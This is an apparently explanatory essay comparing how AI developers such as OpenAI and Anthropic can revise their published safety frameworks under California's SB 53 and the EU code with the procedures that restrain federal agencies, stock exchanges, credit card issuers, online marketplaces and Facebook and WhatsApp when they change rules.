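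It says much less about what those safeguards must be. It describes tiers of capability in detail but doesn't attach particular safeguards to each tier. It also covers OpenAI's internal models only "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model getting round human oversight. It omits the Preparedness Framework's promise that OpenAI will publicly acknowledge lowering its safeguards in response to a rival. If OpenAI deleted that promise, SB 53 probably wouldn't require it to publish an explanation.

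A regulator might argue that the law also covers the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it decides to deploy models. That reference might bring the appendix within the law. The argument would be harder to make for the rest of the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI so clearly identifies the other document as the one meant to satisfy the law.

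The legal document also has its own procedure for changes. Several senior staff and the Safety Advisory Group can propose updates, and OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process. OpenAI presents material updates to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight". It then publishes the changes and its reasons in a changelog within 30 days of the update. The document doesn't say that either body must approve an update or see it before it takes effect. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months.

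Anthropic likewise uses a document other than its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with SB 53. The law's notice rule therefore didn't apply when the company made the most important change yet to its safety promises, dropping its commitment to pause. Gallagher describes this as a failure that current laws can't address. She adds that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with the legal document, because the company designed it to be easy to satisfy.

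A good reason for keeping two documents is that a company that faces penalties for breaking its published framework has an incentive to promise less in it. If legislators extended the penalties to every voluntary policy, companies might delete their more ambitious promises. OpenAI makes a milder version of this point, explaining that the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and reflect evolving practice, and so may use different definitions from the legal document. A duty to give notice would discourage ambitious promises less than a duty to keep them, because a company could still abandon a promise after giving notice.

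### The European code

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must keep a safety and security framework up to date. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. The company must give the European Commission's AI Office access to the update within five business days of confirming it.

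So the regulator hears sooner than the Californian public does, but only after the company has decided. The public has a weaker right, because the code requires companies to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where necessary to deal with systemic risks. Breaking the code doesn't automatically lead to a fine, but if a company also breaches its duties under the AI Act, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, far above the penalty for a single violation in California.

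OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a different legal status in Europe than in California. For the European code, OpenAI describes it as the "publicly available summary" of its safety and security framework, so it may leave out parts of what OpenAI shows to the AI Office. If OpenAI removed a detailed procedure that the summary never mentioned, the AI Office would receive the change and its explanation, but outsiders could not detect the change by comparing versions of the public document.

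### Consumer protection

US consumer law can also apply when a company changes a published policy. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The best-known case on such a change is the FTC's 2004 settlement with Gateway Learning, which sold the reading programme Hooked on Phonics.

Gateway had promised in its privacy policy not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their consent. In 2003, the company began renting the information to marketers and then rewrote the policy to allow it. The FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one, and deceptive not to notify customers of the change. Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. It also agreed not to apply future material changes to information it already held unless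 customers consented.

FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI in February 2024. They warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it adopted looser data practices, such as using customers' data to train AI, and disclosed this only by quietly and retroactively changing its terms. This staff guidance doesn't bind companies or courts. The FTC's power to act comes from Section 5.

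This doctrine suits changes to privacy policies better than changes to safety policies. Gateway's customers had already handed over their information in reliance on a promise, and they couldn't take the information back when the company changed its policy. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, it changed how it would assess future models. A user who disliked the new framework could stop using ChatGPT, and OpenAI wasn't putting anything it had obtained from that user under the old promise to a new use.

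The FTC would have a better case if a company broke a safety promise while still publishing it, much as Gateway rented out data before it changed its policy. Critics accused OpenAI of doing this with its old promise to test fine-tuned models. The FTC would still have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affected their choices. That would be hard to show for most chatbot users, who have probably never read a frontier safety framework. It might be easier for a hospital or bank that had compared companies' safety promises before choosing a supplier.

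## How does notice-and-comment rulemaking restrain a government agency?

California lets an AI developer change its safety framework before explaining why, whereas the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 generally requires federal agencies to explain a rule change before making it.

### The procedure

Suppose a federal agency has a rule that no company may release a model above a biological-weapons threshold until an outside laboratory has tested its safeguards. The agency now wants to let companies do the testing themselves. Under section 553 of the Act, which appears in full in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, it would have to:

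1. Publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, that cites its legal authority and gives either the terms or substance of the proposal or "a description of the subjects and issues involved".
2. Let anyone interested submit "written data, views, or arguments".
3. Consider these comments and issue the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose.
4. Publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

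In the third step, an agency must also respond to significant comments, according to Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, a paper from Harvard's environmental law programme. If a laboratory sent in evidence that companies' own tests miss common jailbreaks, the agency would have to explain why it was going ahead with the rule anyway.

An agency has to follow the same procedure to amend or repeal a rule as to make one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). But the 30-day wait doesn't apply to a rule that "relieves a restriction". In the example, companies could start releasing models without the laboratory test on the day the agency published the final rule.

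Congress presumably meant the 30-day wait to give people time to prepare, which they don't need when a rule loosens restrictions. AI companies seem to follow the same reasoning in their notices to customers. Opponents of a looser federal rule still get the comment period, though section 553 sets no minimum length for it. A law for AI companies that copied only the 30-day wait and its exception for looser rules would not have covered OpenAI's removal of its military ban.

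### Proposing one thing and adopting another

Courts require an agency's final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of its proposal, which roughly means that readers of the proposal should have been able to foresee the final rule as a possibility. This leaves the agency free to revise its proposal, since otherwise it would have no reason to read comments. It also stops the agency from adopting a completely different rule, which would make the comments pointless.

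The Department of Agriculture proposed changes to the foods that a nutrition programme for women and young children would pay for. The proposal discussed sugar in cereals and juice but still allowed flavoured milk. After some commenters objected to the sugar in chocolate milk, the department removed flavoured milk from the list. In *Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block* (1985), a federal appeals court ruled that the chocolate makers had no reason to comment on a proposal that didn't change the rules for their product, and it ordered the department to reopen the comment period.

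The Supreme Court was more lenient in *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007). The Labor Department had proposed extending wage protections to some home-care workers, then decided not to. The Court thought people could foresee that a department considering a change might decide against it.

Courts may also require an agency to show the public the evidence it relies on. The Department of Transportation conceded that it should have taken comments on a study critical to one of its 2024 rules, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the rule. Courts are less strict about how old a proposal is. In November 2026, a judge in Washington let the Labor Department finalise a six-year-old proposal on union disclosure without taking new comments, according to *DOL Prevails Over AFL-CIO's Union Disclosure Rule Challenge* (Brill, 2026).

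Under the logical outgrowth test, an agency couldn't propose to make its rules "clearer", as OpenAI described its January 2024 update, and then delete a ban that the proposal never mentioned.

### The exceptions

Section 553 doesn't apply to military and foreign affairs functions, or to matters of agency management, grants, benefits and contracts. Even a government body could therefore agree to new contract terms, such as those the Pentagon negotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic, without inviting public comment.

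Agencies also don't have to take comments on interpretive rules or general statements of policy. An agency uses an interpretive rule to explain what it thinks an existing law means, and a statement of policy to explain how it plans to use its discretion. Neither legally binds the public. A frontier safety framework resembles a statement of policy, since a company uses it to tell the public how it intends to make decisions about its own models. An agency could usually revise such a document without notice and comment, so a law that required the full procedure for safety frameworks would be stricter with AI companies than the APA is with agencies.

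An agency can't use this exception just by choosing a convenient label. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. issued a declaration threatening to cut federal funding to medical providers who gave gender-affirming care to minors. His lawyers called it a non-binding policy opinion, but a federal judge in Oregon ruled against him in April 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *"Unserious Leaders Are Unsafe," Opines a Federal Judge About RFK, Jr.*, 2026). The plaintiffs relied on the Medicare Act, which requires notice and comment even for some policy statements.

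The most important exception is for "good cause". An agency can skip the proposal if it finds that notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and it must publish its reasons with the rule. Courts interpret this exception narrowly. The Congressional Research Service cites a decision that let the Federal Aviation Administration issue helicopter safety rules for Hawaii without comment after seven fatal accidents in nine months. But the D.C. Circuit rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's attempt to skip comment to relieve a company of compliance costs sooner. Almost every rule costs somebody money, so accepting that argument would have let agencies use the exception nearly all the time.

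A court may let an agency skip notice when the notice itself could cause harm. During the 1970s oil crisis, a court let the government set oil prices without warning because producers who knew of a coming increase could have held back oil. Courts have been more sceptical outside price controls. When the federal energy regulator claimed that developers would rush through damaging projects before stricter permit rules began, the D.C. Circuit answered that developers plan construction well in advance and that the regulator had offered no evidence. An AI company could make a similar argument about some edits that tighten its policy, since a user who learned that a loophole was about to close could exploit it first, but the argument wouldn't work for edits that loosen the policy.

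Agencies that claim good cause often publish an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and invites comments afterwards. Another shortcut is a direct final rule, which takes effect after a comment period unless someone objects. If someone does, the agency normally withdraws it and starts again with an ordinary proposal. The Department of Energy used a direct final rule for stove efficiency standards in 2024, although several states had opposed its earlier attempt. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled in August that the department couldn't use a direct final rule in this case. KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens* quotes Judge Andrew Oldham describing the direct final rule as "a mechanism designed for consensus rulemaking".

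Agencies may take comments even when the law doesn't require it, and many routinely do, according to *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide by ACUS, the federal body that advises on agency procedure. In 1971, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a policy of taking comments on rules about grants, benefits and contracts, which are exempt from the requirement. The policy depended on each administration choosing to keep it, and the department dropped it in March 2025, saying the extra obligations were costly and reduced its flexibility.

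### What courts add

Anyone harmed by a rule can generally challenge it in court. Judges must set aside a rule that an agency made "without observance of procedure required by law". They also check whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under that test, they decide whether the policy is reasonable and whether the agency has reasonably explained it, not whether the policy is wise.

The best-known application of this test involved an edit that loosened a rule. In 1981, the federal road safety agency repealed a requirement for new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it was no longer confident that the belts would do much good. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags alone. The agency had to reconsider, and in 1984 it issued a new requirement.

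*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) set out what an agency must do when it changes policy. For years, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had generally tolerated isolated swear words on television. In 2004, it decided that even a single one could count as indecent, and later applied this view to two Fox broadcasts of an awards show. The Supreme Court upheld the change by five votes to four.

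Under *Fox*, an agency that changes a policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, which must also be lawful. It doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It can't depart from a policy silently or ignore a rule that is still in effect. It must explain the change in more detail if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. The FCC had changed its policy while deciding individual cases, without notice and comment, so the duty to explain can apply even when an agency doesn't have to consult anyone.

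The Court applied the point about reliance to the Labor Department in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016). For decades, the department had accepted that car dealers didn't owe overtime to service advisors, the staff who sell repairs. It reversed that position in 2011 with almost no explanation. The Court refused to defer to the new rule because dealers had built their pay arrangements around the old position. The department had taken comments before the change, but it still had to explain its reasons adequately.

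In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Court set aside the first Trump administration's decision to end DACA, a programme that gave protection from deportation to some people who had come to the country as children. The administration believed the programme was illegal, but it hadn't considered how people had relied on DACA or whether it could keep part of the programme. It could still have ended DACA after addressing those questions. Under these cases, an agency can abandon a promise if it admits that it is doing so and addresses the consequences.

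Courts don't always apply these tests consistently. In June 2026, a judge in Massachusetts struck down a $100,000 fee on H-1B work visa applications, partly because the government had skipped notice and comment. Another federal court had already upheld the fee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026).

Agencies can also benefit from skipping the procedure, even unlawfully. In July 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency issued an interim final rule on pollution from steelmaking that immediately delayed companies' compliance deadlines. Opponents sued, and the agency took comments and replaced the interim rule with a final one in December. In July 2026, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge to the interim rule because it "could provide no meaningful relief" after the agency had completed the procedure. The steelmakers had already benefited from the delay, and no court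 decided whether the agency should have consulted the public first.

The penalty for breaking the procedure may shrink further. The Fifth Circuit calls vacatur, or cancelling the rule, the "default" remedy. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA lets judges cancel a rule for everyone rather than only for those who sued, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*.

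### How often agencies skip the proposal

The best figures come from GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010. The rules it counted as major included those likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year.

| | Major rules | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules published, 2003 to 2010 | 568 | About 30,000 |
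| Share with no proposal stage | About 35% | About 44% |
| Share of those that cited good cause | 77% (±11 points) | 61% (±10 points) |

Most of these agencies had reasons for skipping the proposal other than avoiding the public. GAO examined 123 major rules with no proposal stage more closely. For 84 of them, the agencies cited a statute that let them skip the proposal, dictated the rule's content, or set a deadline that they thought left too little time. About 70% of the 123 involved payments such as disaster aid, which would have reached people later if the agency had waited for comments. Many of the smaller rules were routine, such as new opening hours for drawbridges in Florida. But GAO recorded the agencies' reasons without judging whether they were valid.

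About 31% of final rules between January 20 and July 31, 2025 had no notice and comment, according to a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, cited by Hart-Curran and Kranz. That isn't higher than GAO's older figures, although the two counts may have used different methods. If the second Trump administration is unusual, the difference is probably in which rules it exempts and why. In December 2025, for example, the Justice Department issued a rule removing liability for unintentional discrimination from its civil rights regulations. It exempted the rule as a matter of grants because the underlying law applies to organisations that receive federal money.

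### Do comments change rules?

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2020) surveyed 52 program offices at ten agencies, and almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes to their rules. But officials have an obvious reason to claim that they listen, and an office could answer yes after a single small change.

GAO's 2012 study has better evidence because it compared texts. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 of the 123 major rules after publishing them in final form. They followed up on 51 of these and changed the text of 31, most often because of the comments. In one case, the Department of Homeland Security removed two requirements for screening air cargo, which lowered the rule's cost. The agencies never followed up on the other 26. One of these, which defined a "pre-existing condition" for health insurance, had attracted 4,627 comments. Officials told GAO that the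 comments had informed later guidance, but the agency hadn't published a response.

These results suggest that comments can matter even after a rule takes effect, as long as the agency has to reconsider the rule or chooses to. They don't show how much more the agencies would have changed their rules if they had asked for comments first. They may also overstate the influence of comments, because agencies were probably more likely to follow up on rules they already wanted to fix.

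Political scientists have studied whose comments influence agencies. Marissa Martino Golden, in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), examined comments on eleven rules at three agencies. Businesses wrote most of the comments at two of the agencies, but she didn't find that they had undue influence. Agencies seemed more inclined to listen to commenters who supported the agencies' proposals.

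Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001, a larger sample than Golden's, for *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They compared what commenters wanted with how the final rules differed from the proposals, and found that agencies tended to move towards what businesses wanted but not towards what other groups wanted. This doesn't prove that agencies favoured businesses because they were businesses. Companies can afford lawyers and engineers, and may have sent more useful comments. Either way, a comment process doesn't guarantee much influence for the people a rule is meant to protect.

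### Does the procedure slow agencies down?

*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), which used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, found that agencies issued many rules fairly quickly. Procedural requirements were associated with faster completion, although this association weakened and might even have reversed for older proposals. These results largely contradict some legal scholars' argument that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that answering comments and preparing for lawsuits has become so much work that agencies struggle to make rules at all.

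A second study by the same researchers, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), covered 1950 to 1990 and again found only mixed and fairly weak evidence of a serious problem. But such studies can easily miss rules that an agency never proposed because it expected the procedure to be too much trouble. They are better evidence that agencies can complete the rules they start than that the procedure doesn't discourage agencies from proposing rules.

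### The 2025 memorandum

On April 9, 2025, President Trump told agencies to repeal regulations that conflicted with ten listed Supreme Court decisions or were otherwise unlawful. The White House's *Memorandum on Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (2025) tells them to skip notice and comment where the good-cause exception allows. It argues that keeping a "facially unlawful" regulation is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires repeal. An essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog defended this reading, arguing that a regulation is valid only if it stays within a law passed by Congress.

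The argument for skipping comment is fairly strong when an agency has no choice. In *Friends of Animals v. Bernhardt* (2020), the D.C. Circuit let the Interior Department withdraw rules without comment after the court had found that the department made them improperly. But an agency that decides for itself that a rule is unlawful usually has choices, such as repealing only part of it, and may be wrong about the law. In 1982, the D.C. Circuit ruled that whether a regulation is defective is itself a question "worthy of notice and an opportunity to comment".

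Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies had relied on the memorandum's theory by August 2026, so courts had hardly tested it directly. Rulings on similar arguments mostly went against the government. In 2025, a federal court in Texas rejected the claim that an agency needn't take comments on a new interpretation of a statute. That December, a court in Massachusetts threw out a pause on federal approvals for wind energy, because the agencies' only explanation was that the president had ordered it.

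The government has had some success too. In 2026, the D.C. Circuit excused an agency from explaining a change of position more fully because the court agreed that the law left the agency no choice. An agency can also get away with skipping the procedure if nobody cares enough to sue. In April 2025, the Department of Energy repealed a rule on shower heads with no explanation beyond a presidential order, and nobody sued, perhaps because almost all shower heads already met the old standard.

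### Which restraints would a company lack?

Notice-and-comment rulemaking combines four restraints, and a law for AI companies could adopt some without the others.

| Restraint | On a federal agency | On an AI company now |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | It publishes the proposal and later its reasons | California requires the new text and a justification within 30 days of a change |
| Delay | It allows time for comments and usually waits another 30 days | None required for safety frameworks in California; about a month for Anthropic's usage policy |
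| Duty to answer | It responds to significant comments | None |
| Judicial review | Courts can cancel the rule | Regulators can sue over deception or a breach of state law, but courts don't generally review the company's reasons |

Publicising a proposed rule lets opponents organise before the decision is final, even if the agency isn't inclined to listen. An AI company could give its policy changes as much publicity by posting a redline in advance.

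Delay is most useful when someone can act during it. In February 2026, the Justice Department published a rule that would have cut the time for many immigration appeals from 30 days to 10 and made summary dismissal the default. The department claimed that the changes were only procedural and so didn't need prior comment. But the rule wasn't due to take effect until March, and Judge Randolph Moss cancelled its main provisions the night before. Townhall's *Federal Judge Puts Another Snag in Trump Admin's Deportation Efforts* (2026) quotes his view that such issues should be "considered and addressed before—rather than after—a rule takes effect". The government has appealed. In the steel case, the rule took effect at once and the court acted too late. Anthropic's customers have time to react to a new usage policy, but they can't ask a court to stop it merely because Anthropic's reasons are poor.

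The restraint AI companies most clearly lack is the duty to answer public comments. In the kind of justification California requires, a company can choose which arguments to discuss, whereas an agency must also address its critics' strongest points. In 2025, OpenAI could explain why it was dropping persuasion from the Preparedness Framework without discussing why its own "critical" threshold no longer mattered. When answering was optional, agencies did not follow up on a third of the 77 rules GAO examined, so a company's voluntary promise to consider feedback may not achieve much.

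An AI company can copy rulemaking's publicity, delay and even published answers to comments, but it can't make its own decisions subject to judicial review. It can promise to follow a procedure, as the Department of Health and Human Services did in 1971, and later withdraw the promise. A binding rule is harder to ignore. In June 2026, a judge cancelled the Department of Agriculture's approval of five state projects that restricted food benefits, partly because the department had broken its own regulation on giving notice, according to Mondaq's *District Court Vacates USDA Approval Of Five State SNAP Pilot Projects*. Courts could probably hold an AI company to its procedure in the same way only if a statute or an enforceable contract required it, as is already the case for rule changes at some private bodies.

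Reviewing a company's reasons would be harder than checking whether it had given notice. A court can compare an agency's reasons with the purposes Congress gave the agency. An AI company has no such mandate, and it may lawfully weaken a safety policy because a competitor is catching up or because the policy costs too much. A judge could decide whether the company had admitted the change and answered its critics, but could not decide whether its reasons were good enough unless the legislature had first decided what the policy was for.

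## What happened when private bodies had to announce rule changes in advance?

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let its users comment and vote on changes to its terms. Its subsidiary WhatsApp gave users about a month's warning of a new privacy policy in 2021, and many people installed rival apps. The law requires US stock exchanges to file rule changes with a regulator, US banks to warn credit card customers about changes to their terms, and online marketplaces in the EU to do the same for their sellers. All of these bodies are more like AI companies than federal agencies are, because they write their own rules and have commercial reasons to change them.

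### Facebook's three votes

Early in 2009, Facebook changed its terms of service and announced the change only in a company blog post, according to the legal website FindLaw. Users worried about who controlled their personal information. About 150,000 of them joined a protest group called "FB Users Against the New TOS", according to EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012), and Facebook went back to the old terms.

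Facebook then drafted a set of principles and a Statement of Rights and Responsibilities to replace its existing terms. It took comments for 30 days, revised the drafts, and asked users to choose between the new documents and the existing terms. The Associated Press' *Facebook users' vote ending way short of threshold* (2009) reported that the result would bind the company only if 30% of active users, or 60 million people, voted. Turnout was 0.32%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). About three-quarters of voters preferred the new documents. Although the result was not binding, Facebook said it would adopt them, ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009) reported.

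The Statement entitled users to vote on later changes too. Facebook had to hold a vote if more than 7,000 users commented on a proposal, and the result would be binding if turnout exceeded 30%, according to EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012). Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said after the first vote that the company would consider lowering the turnout threshold, but it was still 30% three years later.

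Facebook users forced two votes on proposed policy changes in 2012. That spring, they left 10,500 comments on the English version of a proposed privacy policy, and a campaign called Europe v. Facebook generated 30,000 on the German version. In November, Facebook proposed several more changes, including abolishing the votes. That proposal drew more than 20,000 comments, which triggered a vote from December 3 to December 10, The Daily Dot reported.

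| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New principles and terms | New terms and privacy policy | New terms and privacy policy, and an end to voting |
| Votes cast | Over 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Turnout | 0.32% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Votes needed to bind Facebook | About 60 million | Over 250 million | About 300 million |
| Result | 74% for the new documents | 87% for the old documents | 88% for the old documents |
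| Outcome | Facebook adopted the new documents | Facebook adopted the new documents | Facebook adopted the new documents |

Facebook published the June vote figures after an outside auditor had confirmed them, and said it would adopt the new documents that day. An auditor also confirmed the December vote count, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*, and Facebook again went ahead with its changes.

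### Was the 30% threshold the problem?

The threshold made the votes almost meaningless. As Facebook grew from about 200 million users to a billion, the number of votes needed to bind it rose fivefold. In the December 2012 vote, turnout would have had to be nearly 450 times higher to bind the company. Turnout was that low even though Facebook had emailed more than a billion people about the vote.

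Facebook's communications chief, Elliot Schrage, argued instead that the low turnout in the June vote showed that 30% was unachievable. He proposed replacing the votes with a system that would produce "more meaningful feedback and engagement", the German broadcaster DW reported. Facebook also complained that the procedure "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality", according to AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012).

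The complaint about comments is partly fair. An organised campaign could easily collect 7,000 comments, whether or not they raised anything new, and Facebook then had to hold a worldwide vote. But the company could have raised the threshold or judged comments by their content without abolishing the votes.

The turnout problem was harder to solve. The December result would have bound Facebook only if the turnout threshold had been below 0.07%, which would have let about one user in 1,500 decide for everyone else. But users who ignored the vote hadn't endorsed the changes. Most had probably never read the documents, and a vote gives a company little information about people who have no opinion.

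Facebook also asked users to choose between two complete sets of documents. EPIC, which urged people to vote no in December, objected that the changes would end voting, remove spam blocking and combine users' information with data from Instagram. A user who objected only to the Instagram provision could not reject it alone, whereas an agency that receives comments on a proposed regulation can drop one provision and keep the rest.

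Facebook users had the most influence in 2009, when their protest made the company restore its old terms and their comments helped shape the replacements. Facebook had given no meaningful advance notice of the change they protested. Users later gained a formal right to vote on changes, but no vote ever stopped one that Facebook wanted. Facebook then followed its own amendment procedure to abolish that right, although 88% of voters objected.

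### WhatsApp's postponed privacy policy

In early January 2021, WhatsApp users saw a pop-up message about a new privacy policy. DW reported that they had to accept it by February 8 or WhatsApp would suspend or delete their accounts. That gave them about a month's notice. Anthropic gives its customers similar notice when it changes its usage policy, but without an on-screen ultimatum.

Many people responded by trying other messaging apps. Telegram claimed on January 12 that 25 million people had joined in the previous 72 hours, according to Social Media Today. This figure doesn't measure how many people left WhatsApp, because people can use both apps and Telegram would have gained some users anyway. But the defections worried Facebook enough to act. It announced a delay on January 15, according to Vanian's *WhatsApp delays privacy policy changes after users defect to rivals* (Fortune, 2021).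 WhatsApp moved the date to May 15, promised not to suspend or delete anyone's account on February 8, and said it would do more to explain its privacy practices, according to *WhatsApp delays its privacy policy update by three months* (The Next Web, 2021).

WhatsApp said users had misunderstood the policy. It said the update "does not expand our ability to share data with Facebook" and mainly concerned new ways of communicating with businesses, Silicon UK reported. Personal conversations would stay encrypted, so neither WhatsApp nor Facebook could read them. The notice itself contributed to the confusion. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, told DW that the announcement was "extremely short" and "trivial", and that he wasn't surprised people didn't know what they were being asked to accept.

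In 2016, WhatsApp updated its policy to tell users that it would share their data with Facebook, but most didn't notice, according to Be Connected's *What does the WhatsApp privacy update mean for you?*, a page on the website of Australia's online safety regulator. If WhatsApp's account of the 2021 update is right, users protested against the smaller change. The 2021 ultimatum probably explains much of the difference in reaction, because it forced everyone to make a decision. Users may also have become more suspicious of Facebook by then.

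The delay gave users three more months to read the policy, ask questions or move their conversations elsewhere, and it gave WhatsApp time to correct what it considered misinformation. WhatsApp didn't offer to rewrite the policy, and it went ahead with the update in May. Later that month, it said it had no plans to limit the app for people who hadn't accepted. The backlash doesn't seem to have changed what WhatsApp could do with the data of those who did.

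This was a poor result for users who wanted WhatsApp to share less data with Facebook, but a better one for users who objected only to losing their accounts. The case is therefore weak evidence that notice changes a company's policy, and fairly good evidence that notice can change how the company imposes the policy.

### Stock exchanges

US stock exchanges are private businesses that write rules for the brokers who trade on them. Under Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, an exchange must file each proposed rule change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, and explain its purpose. The SEC publishes the proposal, invites comments, and normally has 45 days from publication to decide or to start a longer review. It must approve the change if the change is consistent with the Act and disapprove it otherwise.

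The SEC's review of exchanges' rule changes is the closest legal model for a notice rule that covers AI companies, because a private company drafts the change and a public body can stop it. The SEC judges the exchange's proposal, whereas an AI company judges its own revisions to its safety framework and a federal agency judges its own proposal after reading the public's comments. Congress also gave the SEC standards to apply, such as protecting investors and avoiding unnecessary burdens on competition. The SEC can therefore reject a change that conflicts with the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act, even if the exchange has described it honestly.

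However, an exchange can put many changes into effect as soon as it files them, including most fee changes, explanations of existing rules and changes it considers uncontroversial. The SEC still publishes the filing for comment and has 60 days to suspend the change and begin a full review.

The Boston Stock Exchange filed a "non-controversial" rule change on February 27, 2008, to take effect that day. The SEC (2008) published it for comment about three weeks later. The procedure is much the same today. NYSE National, an exchange in the New York Stock Exchange group, filed changes to two series of its rules on May 19, 2026. Eight days later, the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE National, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026) invited comments on rules that already applied.

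The SEC has repeatedly tried to increase the share of filings that take effect immediately, though it is unclear what that share is. It has to read every filing, so it has good reason to want fewer of them to wait for its approval. The SEC (1994) allowed uncontroversial changes and some changes to exchanges' systems to take effect on filing. In 2001, the SEC's *Proposed Rule Changes of Self-Regulatory Organizations* proposed extending this to most trading rules so that exchanges could change their markets faster. In 2008, the SEC issued guidance that it expected to "result in a broader range of rule changes qualifying for immediate effectiveness".

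In 2020, the SEC moved in the opposite direction on a related procedure. Exchanges jointly run national plans for tasks such as distributing stock prices, and they could previously change the fees under those plans as soon as they filed an amendment. The SEC could cancel the amendment within 60 days, but customers might already have been charged by then (SEC, 2020). It decided to require comment and approval before fee changes took effect. The power to reverse a change to a safety policy would likewise be less useful if the company released a model while the regulator was still deciding.

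Exchanges may also have to file when they change how a rule is applied without changing its text. The SEC's definition of a rule change includes certain statements that alter "the meaning, administration, or enforcement of an existing rule", according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). For example, an exchange that has always fined brokers for late reports might have to file a statement that it will now ignore delays of up to an hour. A similar definition for AI companies could have covered OpenAI's disputed explanation of when its safeguards against misalignment applied, which comparing versions of the policy would not have detected.

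The SEC can block or suspend a rule change, but its legal powers don't show how often it does so or how often exchanges revise proposals to avoid a refusal. Even a count of disapprovals would miss any proposal that an exchange never filed because it expected a refusal. The case for this model therefore rests more on the SEC's legal powers than on a record of altered rules.

### Credit cards and online marketplaces

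Two other laws set a fixed notice period and give the people affected a remedy, without asking a regulator to approve each change.

The Credit Card Act of 2009 introduced the 45-day notice for US credit cards, according to a Federal Reserve rule from that year. The detailed requirements were still in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR) in July 2026, under *Subsequent disclosure requirements*. If a bank makes a significant change to a card's terms, it must write to each affected customer at least 45 days before the change takes effect. The notice must give that date and summarise most changes in a table. If the bank is raising an interest rate, it must also give up to four main reasons, in order of importance.

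Customers can reject some changes. A bank that wants to add a $50 annual fee, for example, has to tell customers how to refuse it and provide a toll-free phone number. A customer who calls before the deadline doesn't have to pay the fee, but the bank can stop her from using the card for new purchases.

Customers can't use this right against a change in the interest rate or an increase in the minimum payment, and they lose it if they are more than 60 days late with a required payment. Other rules partly make up for the interest rate exception by limiting when banks can raise the rate on money a customer has already borrowed. Banks don't have to give this notice when they reduce a charge.

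The credit card rule also requires banks to give the full 45 days' notice even when a customer has accepted a clause reserving the bank's right to change its terms. Companies often treat such a clause as agreement to any later change, but under the rule, neither accepting it nor continuing to use the card counts as agreement to a particular change.

Since 2020, Article 3 of the EU's platform-to-business regulation has required online marketplaces and similar services to give the businesses that use them at least 15 days' notice of a change to their terms, and longer if the businesses need more time to adapt their technology or operations. Businesses can end the contract during the notice period. A change imposed without proper notice is void. If a marketplace raised its commission from 10% to 15% overnight, a seller could argue that the 10% rate still applied, without having to show that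 15% was unfair.

The marketplace can skip the 15 days' notice when a law requires it to act sooner or when it must deal with an urgent threat such as fraud or malware. A seller can also waive the notice. Listing new products during the notice period generally counts as a waiver, so a seller who adds products every day could lose the protection without intending to. This is close to the implied consent that the credit card rule does not allow.

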